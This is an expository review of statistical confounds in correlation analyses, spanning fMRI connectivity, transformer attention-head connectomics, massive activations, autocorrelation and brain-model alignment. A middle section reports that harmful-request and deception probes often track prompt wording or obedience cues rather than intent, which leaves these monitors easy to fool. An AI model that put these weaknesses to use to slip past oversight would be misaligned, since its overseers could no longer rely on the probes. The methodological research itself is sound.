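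Whether the opposed networks reported in 2005 are real cannot be settled without an independent measurement of the connections in a living human brain, and no such standard exists. Recordings from electrodes placed on the surface of the brain come closest. They confirmed that some of the negative correlations have a counterpart in electrical activity, while others appeared in the fMRI data only after the regression and had none.

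Murphy and Fox also argue against dismissing a result because it appears only with global signal regression, since noise may have hidden it in the analysis without regression. Reviewers often ask for both analyses and may dismiss such a result. Murphy and Fox think it is better to compare global signal regression with other corrections for global noise, although all of these change the pattern of correlations to some extent.

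They advise choosing whichever method best predicts what one wants to know. This can work when there is something to predict, such as how regions will respond to a task or what an electrode will record. It is much harder when comparing patients with controls, because the difference in connectivity is what the study is trying to find out. Gotts and colleagues had tried to get around this by testing whether the connections that differed between the groups also tracked the severity of social symptoms among the autistic participants. Only the pipeline that used recordings of heartbeat and breathing passed this test ($r = -0.28$, $p < 0.027$), but they had taken the regions from their own earlier study, where they had used the same pipeline to find them.

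## Shared signals and confounded prompts in language models

In brain imaging, breathing and head movement can make signals from separate regions correlate. In a language model, the shared input text can have the same effect. If a passage makes two attention heads active on the same tokens, their signals correlate even if neither head affects the other. Labels can also correlate with unrelated properties of the prompts. If the deceptive prompts in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a probe can learn to measure length and appear to detect deception.

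### Why attention heads share an input

In a standard transformer, all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds its output to it, so they cannot influence one another while the model processes a fixed text. Apart from chance, any correlation between them must come from their shared input or from shared weights. In brain imaging, by contrast, researchers can rarely rule out a direct connection between two regions.

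Li and colleagues, who correlated the lengths of the heads' output vectors in *Transformer Connectomics*, regard this common input as the main artefact in their data. They estimate that it inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer to regress the length of the residual stream out of every head's signal before correlating the heads, a step they compare to global signal regression.

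The correction is probably weak. It regresses out only the length of the shared input, a single number, while the input itself is a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The model also rescales this vector to a standard length before it reaches the heads, so the heads mostly share its direction. The paper's notation indicates that the regressor comes from the residual stream at the start of the model, which contains nothing that later layers add. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, two small open models, heads in the same layer still correlated strongly after the regression, which Li and colleagues attribute to the common input.

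### Whether the regression forces negative correlations

Removing the average of all signals forces some correlations to be negative, as the proof about global signal regression showed. Removing an outside variable need not. Let $x_i(t)$ be the signal of head $i$ with a mean of zero, $g(t)$ the average over $M$ heads, and $r(t)$ the outside variable, also with a mean of zero. The residuals are $z_i(t) = x_i(t) - \beta_i r(t)$. The average of the weights $\beta_i$ equals the weight $b$ from regressing $g$ on $r$, so

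$$\sum_i z_i(t) = M\,[\,g(t) - b\,r(t)\,]$$

This sum is zero at every token only if $g$ is an exact multiple of $r$. Otherwise its variance is $M^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $g$ and $r$. In that case, the residuals can all correlate positively with one another.

Negative correlations do appear if the heads themselves contribute to the outside variable. Take three independent signals of variance 1, and let $r = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + n$, where $n$ is independent noise of variance $v$. After the regression, any two residuals correlate at

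$$-\frac{1}{2+v}$$

With no noise, the correlation is −0.5, the same as after removing the mean. With $v = 1$ it is −0.33, and with $v = 8$ it is −0.1. A researcher who regressed out the length of the residual stream near the end of the model, after most heads have added to it, would create some spurious negative correlations. Regressing out the length at the start of the model doesn't cause this problem, because no head has written to the residual stream yet.

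Li and colleagues nevertheless set all negative correlations to zero before looking for communities of heads, because their algorithm cannot handle negative values and they wanted to avoid the artefact of global signal regression. Their regression does not force that artefact, so this step may have discarded real information about heads that are active on different tokens.

### Four null models and a test with grouped heads

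The paper describes four null models, each with 10,000 random versions.

| What the researchers randomise | What they keep | What a significant result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The timing of each head's signal, separately for each head | How quickly each signal varies | Correlations between unrelated signals |
| The links in the network of correlated heads | Each head's number of links | Communities that arise only because some heads have many links |
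| The order of heads within each layer, in the weights | The layer of each head | Wiring patterns that depend only on depth |
| The published circuit labels, among the labelled heads | The communities | A chance match between communities and labels |

None of them removes direct influence between heads while preserving their common input. The first removes both, so two heads that merely respond to the same text would easily pass it.

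The tests on Llama-3.1-8B handle the problem better because they compare heads within a layer, which all have the same input. Correlations were about twice as strong within the groups of four heads that share weights as between groups, and the input alone cannot explain that difference. Li and colleagues fixed their hypotheses before collecting the data, and all five tests passed a threshold corrected for multiple testing. Two of the five were bound to pass because they measured similarity in the pathways that use the shared weights.

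In another test, an algorithm divided the heads into communities using only their correlations. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within layers. The chance level is high because the groups are small. Four heads assigned at random to two equally large communities score 69% on average. The method therefore detected the groups, but it did so through a common cause, their shared weights, and not through the influence of one head on another.

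The correlations are also a poor measure of how strongly heads are wired together. Li and colleagues used the weights alone to compute how well each head's output lines up with what later heads read. Across pairs of heads, this alignment correlated with functional connectivity at only 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B and at about zero in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Within Pythia-160M, the correlation reached 0.40 in the early layers and was slightly negative in the late layers.

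### Recovering a known circuit

Li and colleagues then tested whether the communities match the GPT-2 Small circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John, which has 26 heads in seven classes. They recorded the heads on 100,000 tokens of general text and scored the match using normalised mutual information (NMI) and purity. NMI is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its class and 1 if communities and classes coincide. Purity is the share of heads that fall into the community containing most of their class.

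| | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained model, after the regression | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, shuffled class labels (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The purity scores differ much less than the NMI scores. A purity of 0.85 corresponds to 22 of the 26 heads, and 0.70 to about 18. Purity is also a lenient measure, because a single community containing every head would have a purity of 1 but an NMI of 0.

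Comparison with the random-weight model also makes the trained model's NMI look further above chance than it is. The random-weight model scores 0.05, while the trained model's own communities score 0.17 with shuffled labels, which is the better estimate of chance. The trained model still scores clearly above this, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006 across the four tests.

Depth could explain some of what remains. The heads in this circuit that detect a repeated name are mostly in early layers, and those that copy the answer are in late ones. If the common input makes communities follow layers, the communities will partly match the classes even if the correlations carry no information about what the heads do. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels among all 26 heads, which also breaks the link between class and depth. Shuffling only among heads at similar depths would be a stricter test.

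### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used whole correlation matrices as data. For each of about 10,000 texts per model, they correlated every pair of neurons in a layer, using "neuron" for an entry of the layer's hidden state. They then trained a graph neural network, which is a network that takes a set of connections as input, to predict the model's perplexity on the text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

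$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

On texts held back from training, the correlations explained 85% of the variation in perplexity ($R^2$) for GPT-2 and about 90% for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Probes trained on the activations themselves explained only about 40%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance is closely tied to how neurons are functionally connected.

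The text could affect both the correlations between neurons and the model's perplexity. The texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and perplexity tends to be lower on longer texts because later tokens have more context. Length also affects the correlations. If tokens were independent, correlations between unrelated neurons would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a text of $T$ tokens, which is 0.06 for 256 tokens and 0.03 for 1,024. A flexible network could estimate the length from this scatter. Length is unlikely to fully explain the link between the correlations and perplexity, since the total strength of the correlations had no clear relationship with perplexity. But Zheng and colleagues did not report how well length alone predicts perplexity, so its contribution is unknown.

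Zheng and colleagues also did not test an untrained model. This matters because correlations already predicted perplexity after eight steps of training, when Pythia-160M's average perplexity was about 43,000. The model had learned almost nothing by then, since giving every token in its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 the same probability would produce a perplexity of roughly 50,000. They suggest that informative connections form early and that performance is built on them. Another explanation is that the architecture passes on properties of the text, such as how often words repeat, even without training. Researchers could check this directly, because Pythia's developers published the untrained weights.

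The study also found that setting the most strongly connected neurons to zero raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of up to 263, far more than zeroing weakly connected ones. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but it doesn't show that the connections between them do, since neurons can be strongly correlated simply because their activations are unusual.

### A few very large activations

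Some transformer activations are far larger than the rest. Under a common definition, used in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found such outliers in a few fixed dimensions, mainly at the start of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The size of the largest activations varies a lot between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

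These dimensions can dominate measures of similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. In the final layer of XLNet, an early transformer with 768 dimensions, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. The large dimension contributes about $180^2 = 32{,}400$ to the dot product of any two tokens, and the other 767 together contribute about 460 to the squared length of each. Two unrelated words therefore have a cosine similarity of about

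$$\frac{32{,}400}{32{,}400 + 460} \approx 0.99$$

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed this one dimension and recomputed the similarities, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones. So the dimension had determined which words looked alike as well as how alike they looked. Yet the dimensions that dominated the similarity measure were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions when individually set to zero. Standardising every dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the similarities closer to human judgments of how similar words are.

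Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular way to compare whole layers, has the same weakness. For centred activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one column of each matrix is far larger than the rest, this reduces to the squared correlation between those two columns. Two layers that pass on the same outlier would look nearly identical whatever else they compute. The measure remains in use, for example in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), which compares 11 sites in every layer. Some researchers now guard against outliers. For *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), they removed the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing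 CKA, and for *LastOPD* (2026) they repeated the calculation without the largest 1%.

Pearson's coefficient adjusts for the scale of each neuron, so a neuron that is always large does not distort it, but a large value on a single token can. Suppose two unrelated neurons each have a standard deviation of 1, except that both jump to 20 on the first token. In a text of $T$ tokens, the jump acts as a shared signal with variance $c \approx 400/T$, so by the formula $c/(1+c)$ the neurons correlate at 0.61 when $T$ is 256 and at 0.28 when $T$ is 1,024. This is another way for text length to affect a correlation matrix. Leaving out the first token helps, but standardisation does not.

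Large activations may also affect the functional networks that Liu and colleagues found in language models. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which imaging researchers use to split a brain scan into networks. ICA treats the recorded signals $X$ as a mixture $X = AS$ of independent sources $S$, and the large entries of $A$ show which neurons belong to each network. Liu and colleagues derived ten template networks from 100 texts, decomposed another 100 texts one at a time, and counted how many of the resulting networks resembled each template. They considered two networks similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in either.

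Liu and colleagues chose this threshold because networks above it looked reasonably similar, without calculating how often chance alone would exceed it. Two networks of 30 neurons pass if they share at least 11, which two random sets from GPT-2's 9,216 neurons would almost never do. But neurons with large variance tend to have large entries in $A$ whatever the text, so a handful of them could produce many of the matches. The counts also varied widely between models. One GPT-2 template had 208 matches in encyclopedia text, while in ChatGLM3-6B half of the templates had none in any kind of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, but testing this would require more components and longer texts.

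When Liu and colleagues masked the ten networks, GPT-2's accuracy at classifying news fell from 86% to 56%, while masking a random 15% of neurons left it at 85%. Random neurons are a weak comparison if the networks consist of neurons with unusually large outputs. A better comparison would mask the same number of neurons, chosen only for their variance. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking the networks cut accuracy to exactly zero on five of seven tasks, including some with only two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, so the result cannot show that the networks have specific functions.

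Researchers cannot easily build a model without these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the models developed the same kind of outlier inside it. The paper takes this as evidence that the outliers have a function. If so, it is sensible to exclude them from a similarity measure, but wrong to assume the model does not need them.

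### Prompts that differ in more than their label

Probes can be confounded in a different way, by the source of their examples. Researchers who want a probe for harmful requests often take the harmful examples from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so any difference between the datasets can help predict the label. A brain imaging study would have the same problem if it scanned all the patients at one hospital and all the controls at another.

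Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the rest of the wording, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

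The instructions to GPT-4o suggested "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", so some of the harmless requests may have been odd enough to cause false alarms. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, often with over 95% accuracy. The probes also missed harmful requests, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. One trained on a different set of harmful questions detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. Yet the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly.

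Deception probes have a similar problem, because researchers often create the training examples by instructing a model to be honest or to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of this instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of training data only 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but they could also be detecting the instruction. The stress tests in *Position* (2026) suggest that probes detect something more superficial than intent, because existing deception probes often raised false alarms when a model was being openly sarcastic, rehearsing a deceptive line as an actor, or translating one.

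### How a probe ends up below chance

A small model of a probe shows what happens when a cue and a label go together in training. Let $y = \pm 1$ be whether a statement is true and $q = \pm 1$ a cue, such as whether the answer follows instructions. Suppose the activation is

$$h = a\,y\,u + b\,q\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two signals. A simple probe uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. If truth and the cue are balanced but correlate at $\rho$ in the training data, this difference points along $a\,u + \rho\,b\,v$, and the probe's average score for a new statement is

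$$a^2 y + \rho\,b^2 q$$

If the cue always matches the label in training, $\rho = 1$. On test statements where the cue is reversed, $q = -y$ and the score becomes $(a^2 - b^2)\,y$. If the cue is the stronger signal, the probe gives false statements higher truth scores than true ones. If every combination of truth and cue is equally common in the training data, $\rho = 0$ and the cue drops out of the score.

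### Matching the prompts

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on data that separate truth from such cues. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the simplest comparison, true answers come with the assistant's prompt and false ones with a character's prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In the matched version, both answers follow the same character's prompt.

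They also built a test in which true answers break an instruction and false answers follow it. For example, the model might have to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
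|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements of fact, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

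Two of the probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored below chance once the prompts matched. Losing the prompt as a clue would only have lowered their scores to 0.5. They fell further because the false answer fits the character, so it is more likely than the true answer and follows the instructions more closely.

The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt barely changed, as expected from its design. But it had the worst score of all when truth conflicted with obedience. Matching on the prompt removed the prompt as a clue but left obedience as one, just as matching patients and controls on age does not control for head motion.

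The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. To its training data they added questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer is the disobedient and less likely one. These questions were meant to remove obedience as a cue, so the probe's perfect score on obedience is expected. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. It scored at least 0.9 on the characters in all three models.

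Language model researchers can write prompts for any missing combination of label and cue, whereas imaging researchers cannot produce a restless control for every restless patient. They can also remove a suspected clue and measure the effect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models whether they would have given the same answer without an answer key, and compared results when the models' earlier reasoning was in view and when it was removed. Removing the reasoning lowered every probe's scores, though only negligibly for two kinds of probe on the model Kimi K3. The same two kinds did badly on two smaller models, where they wrongly flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers.

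Researchers can only balance the cues they have thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B for particular cues, including obedience, and it passed every test almost perfectly. But it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, and the team concluded that other confounds remain to be found.

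## Series that correlate because they change slowly

Two signals can correlate strongly without a common cause if both change slowly. The statistician Udny Yule described these "nonsense correlations" in 1926. In his example, the death rate correlated with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England because both had been falling for decades.

### Autocorrelation and the effective sample size

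Autocorrelation is the correlation between a signal and a delayed copy of itself. For a signal $x$ with a mean of zero, the autocorrelation at a lag of $k$ readings is

$$\rho_x(k) = \frac{\sum_t x_t\,x_{t+k}}{\sum_t x_t^2}$$

A series' autocorrelation at a lag of one is high if each reading resembles the one before. Voxel signals are autocorrelated partly because the blood's response to a brief event lasts for several volumes.

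Suppose that two unrelated signals each switch once between a high and a low level, halfway through a recording. They correlate at exactly 1 or −1, whether the researcher takes ten readings or ten thousand, because the extra readings only repeat the same two levels. Most signals are less extreme, but the principle is the same. For two long, unrelated signals with $N$ readings each, the variance of the correlation coefficient is about

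$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

If the autocorrelations at a lag of one are $a$ and $b$, and they shrink by the same factor with each further step, then $\rho_x(k)\rho_y(k) = (ab)^{|k|}$ and the sum is $(1+ab)/(1-ab)$. The signals therefore carry as much evidence about their correlation as a smaller number of independent readings, the effective sample size:

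$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

With 1,000 readings and $a = b = 0.9$, the effective sample size is $1000 \times 0.19/1.81 \approx 105$. A correlation between 1,000 independent readings is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds about 0.06, but with 105 it has to exceed 0.19. With the lower threshold, roughly half of all unrelated pairs of these signals would be declared significant. If only one of the signals is autocorrelated, $ab = 0$ and the effective sample size remains 1,000.

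In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (2019), Afyouni, Smith and Nichols trace the formula to a 1935 paper by Maurice Bartlett. To show what happens without a correction, they correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. Chance should have produced about six significant correlations, but they found 40. After their own correction, which estimates each region's autocorrelation separately, three remained significant. Autocorrelation varies a lot between regions. One region in the right insula had almost none, while a region that controls movement had so much that its correlation was no longer significant after the correction. A single correction for the whole brain would therefore be too weak for some pairs of regions and too strong for others.

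### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and correlated each neuron's firing rate with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons. When Meijer replaced the price with random numbers, which have no autocorrelation, the share fell to 4.9%. Removing the slow trends from the price also greatly reduced the number of significant correlations.

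Testing 40,010 neurons produces false positives even without autocorrelation, but that explains only part of the result. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, 34.7% of the neurons still passed, and 41.5% passed a permutation test that shuffled the individual prices. Shuffling destroys the slow trend in the prices, so the test compares a slow series with fast ones, which rarely correlate strongly with anything.

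Two other methods, both from *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020), brought the share of neurons that passed close to 5%. A session permutation keeps each series intact and pairs it with a series from a different session. Meijer compared each neuron with 1,000 stretches of prices from other dates, and 5.6% of the neurons passed. The linear shift method correlates a stretch of one series with simultaneous, earlier and later stretches of the other, and tests whether the simultaneous correlation is unusually strong. With this method, 4.2% passed.

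Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repetitions of an experiment, so even a perfect fit within one session is only one observation. Harris simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, then used regression to predict an unrelated variable from that activity. The variable either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or drifted like the neurons' activity. The table shows how often each method found a relationship.

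| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Cross-validation, later trials predicted from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Cross-validation fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and many researchers trust it to expose false patterns. It fails here because the held-out trials are next to the trials used for fitting, or at least share the same drift. The linear shift method avoids this problem, but it is guaranteed to work only if one of the series is stationary, meaning that it has no consistent trend from the start of a session to the end.

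The most reliable method in the simulations requires the experimenter to randomise one of the variables. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a task in which a stimulus is more likely to appear on the left for about 100 trials, then on the right. If an electrode slips and loses a neuron after the first block, the neuron will seem to prefer the left. To test for this, the experimenter can generate thousands of other block schedules by the same random rule and check whether the neuron's activity fits the real schedule unusually well. If the electrode lost the neuron partway through, the recorded activity will fit many of the alternative schedules too.

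### Whether connectivity changes during a scan

Autocorrelation is also central to a dispute about functional connectivity. Many researchers believe that connections between brain regions strengthen and weaken within minutes, and they study this by dividing a scan into windows and computing a correlation in each. In *Evaluation of confound regression strategies for the mitigation of micromovement artifact*, Lydon-Staley, Ciric and colleagues (2019) used 11 windows from each scan of about six minutes and measured how much each connection varied by dividing the variance of its 11 values by their mean.

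Correlations computed within windows vary even if the connection is constant. For two unconnected regions with lag-one autocorrelations of 0.7, a window of 40 volumes has an effective sample size of $40 \times 0.51/1.49 \approx 14$, so the correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.27$ from window to window. If the windows overlap, the estimates also rise and fall smoothly, which makes the variation look like a real process.

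To find out whether the variation is larger than this, researchers can construct surrogate data, which are artificial signals that share chosen properties with the real ones but lack the claimed effect. A common method is phase randomisation. A Fourier transform writes the signal of region $j$ as a sum of waves:

$$x_j(t) = \sum_f A_{jf}\cos(2\pi f t + \phi_{jf})$$

The amplitude $A_{jf}$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $f$, and the phase $\phi_{jf}$ is its position in time. The researcher adds a random angle $\theta_f$ to the phase at each frequency, using the same angle for every region. The autocorrelation of a signal depends only on its amplitudes, so it stays the same. The covariance between regions $i$ and $j$ over the whole scan is proportional to

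$$\sum_f A_{if}A_{jf}\cos(\phi_{if}-\phi_{jf})$$

The angle $\theta_f$ cancels in the difference, so the overall connectivity stays the same too. The randomisation removes any tendency for the connection to be stronger at particular times. If the windowed correlations vary more in the real scan than in 95% of the surrogates, the researcher rejects the hypothesis of constant connectivity. Using a different angle for each region would instead test whether the regions are connected at all. Li and colleagues used phase randomisation in this second way on attention heads.

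The surrogates behave like steady, filtered noise, so a burst of head motion can make a real scan differ from them and give a significant result even if the brain's connections did not change. Phase randomisation also treats the signal as a loop, so the end of each surrogate runs smoothly into its beginning. Drifting signals don't do this, and the method produced many false positives in Harris's simulations. It should do better on fMRI, since Harris notes that fMRI signals resemble filtered noise more closely than recordings of single neurons do.

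Failing to detect changes in connectivity is also weak evidence that there were none. *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?* reports simulations indicating that changes are almost impossible to detect in a typical ten-minute session. It found no evidence of changes in any single recording from macaques or humans, but averaging the measures over sessions or subjects revealed changes in most connections. Connectivity therefore probably varies, but it is hard to support a claim about how it varied in one person during one short scan.

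The variation may arise because people move more at some times than at others and grow sleepy as a scan goes on. Lydon-Staley and colleagues tested 12 corrections for head motion on 393 young people who had kept fairly still. How well a correction worked depended on the measure, but those that included global signal regression were the most consistently effective.

### Tokens from the same document

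Text is also autocorrelated, because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence and all the tokens in a document share a topic, a style and usually an author. A language model adds to this dependence because it computes its activations at each token partly from the tokens before it.

Suppose a researcher compares a feature's activation on 10 news articles and 10 blog posts of 500 tokens each, which makes 10,000 tokens. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the activations on two tokens from the same document, and $m$ the number of tokens per document. For comparisons between groups of documents, the effective sample size is

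$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 385 independent ones. Longer documents would barely raise this figure, which cannot exceed the number of documents divided by $\rho$, here 400. A p-value computed as if all 10,000 tokens were independent greatly overstates the evidence.

Splitting tokens at random into training and test sets causes a similar problem for probes. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each of the 20 documents and gives all its tokens the resulting label. The labels are unrelated to the text, but a probe on a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has more than enough weights to fit any labelling of 20 documents. If tokens from the same document have similar activations, a probe trained on a random 80% of the tokens may score far above 50% on the other 20%, because they come from the same documents.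 On new documents labelled the same way, it would be right about half the time.

### Shuffled splits in comparisons of models and brains

The effect of such splits is well documented in studies that compare language models with brains. Researchers give a model the text that people read or hear in a scanner, then fit a regression that predicts each voxel's signal from the model's activations. The model's brain score is the accuracy of these predictions on held-out data. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, did best, and on one dataset it explained all the variance that was not due to noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain also processes language by prediction.

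The study assigned readings to the training and test sets at random. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, so sentences from one passage could be in both sets. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a predictor that contained no language. It gave similar values to readings that were close together within a passage and unrelated values to readings from different passages. With random splits, this predictor outperformed GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments, and it accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In a dataset of people listening to stories, it explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

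Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT2-XL seemed most brain-like. The early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers scored best when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models. The table shows how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL was also explained by simpler predictors. The predictors in the last column are the position of a sentence or word and, for the fMRI datasets, the number of words per reading. For the passages, they also include GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context.

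| Dataset | Closeness in time (shuffled splits) | Position and other simple predictors (whole passages, sentences or stories held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI, 10 people | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Sentences, electrodes on the brain, 5 people | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI, 5 people | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores was significant only if the comparison included two simple word-vector models along with the language models.

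These percentages do not cleanly separate the effects of language from those of timing. Sentences in the same passage share a topic, so a predictor based on closeness in time also picks up some effects of meaning, as Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge. Position may also reflect meaning, since activity at many sites in the electrode data rises over the course of a sentence, possibly because the brain is building up the sentence's meaning. The datasets cannot distinguish these explanations, so the results do not rule out that the brain's responses are related to language.

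They also concern only three small datasets. Nastase, reviewing an earlier version of the paper in *Open reviews* (2025), agreed about the shuffled splits but warned readers not to dismiss the whole field. Other researchers had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, including one of 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues make a similar point in the published version. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had shuffled its splits. But seven of the eight studies they identified as using shuffled splits did not clearly say so, which makes the error hard to spot.

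A match between model activations and brain activity may hold up under better methods and still reveal little about how the brain works. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), transformer activations predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. But the layers that predicted it best were not the ones expected from measures of prediction or information compression.

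### Splitting, clustering and permuting by document

The simplest remedy is to keep each document entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This necessarily reduced the timing-only predictor's brain score to zero, because that predictor treats the passages as unrelated. Dividing a single long document into consecutive blocks is less safe, as the failures of blocked cross-validation in Harris's simulations suggest. The model's activations in a later block can also contain information from an earlier one, unless the researcher restarts the model's context at the boundary. Splitting by document also doesn't remove patterns that all documents share. Position predicted brain activity well even when whole passages were held out, because it has the same effect in each passage.

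For p-values, one option is to cluster the standard errors. Let $e_t$ be the deviation of token $t$ from the overall mean. The clustered standard error of the mean adds up the deviations within each document $d$ before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_d\Big(\sum_{t \in d} e_t\Big)^2}$$

If a document's tokens all deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error increases. The mathematical justification for this estimate depends on having many documents. With few documents, the estimated standard error tends to be too small, and it is safer to average the values within each document and compare the averages.

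In *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Adolf, Weston and colleagues (2014) tested block permutation, which shuffles blocks of consecutive volumes instead of single volumes, on both simulated data and real scans. The simulations had 500 voxels with a modest lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4 and no real effect. Shuffling single volumes produced at least one false positive in 81% of the simulations. Blocks of five reduced this to 11.3%, and blocks of 20 to 5.4%, close to the intended 5%.

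Adolf and colleagues then analysed 1,465 resting-state scans as if the participants had been doing a task in alternating 30-second periods. Any voxel that seemed to respond to this imaginary task was a false positive. With blocks of 23 volumes, about 4% of the scans contained at least one false positive. An earlier study had found false positives in 27 to 34% of nearly the same scans with the standard method in SPM, a widely used analysis program. Adolf and colleagues recommend blocks of at least 20 volumes, and at least four or five blocks per scan.

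The document is the natural block in text. If each document has a single label, the researcher shuffles the labels among documents. If the label changes within documents, the researcher can pair one document's activations with another's sequence of labels, as in a session permutation. Harris advises using at least five sessions in a session permutation, since five allow 120 orderings.

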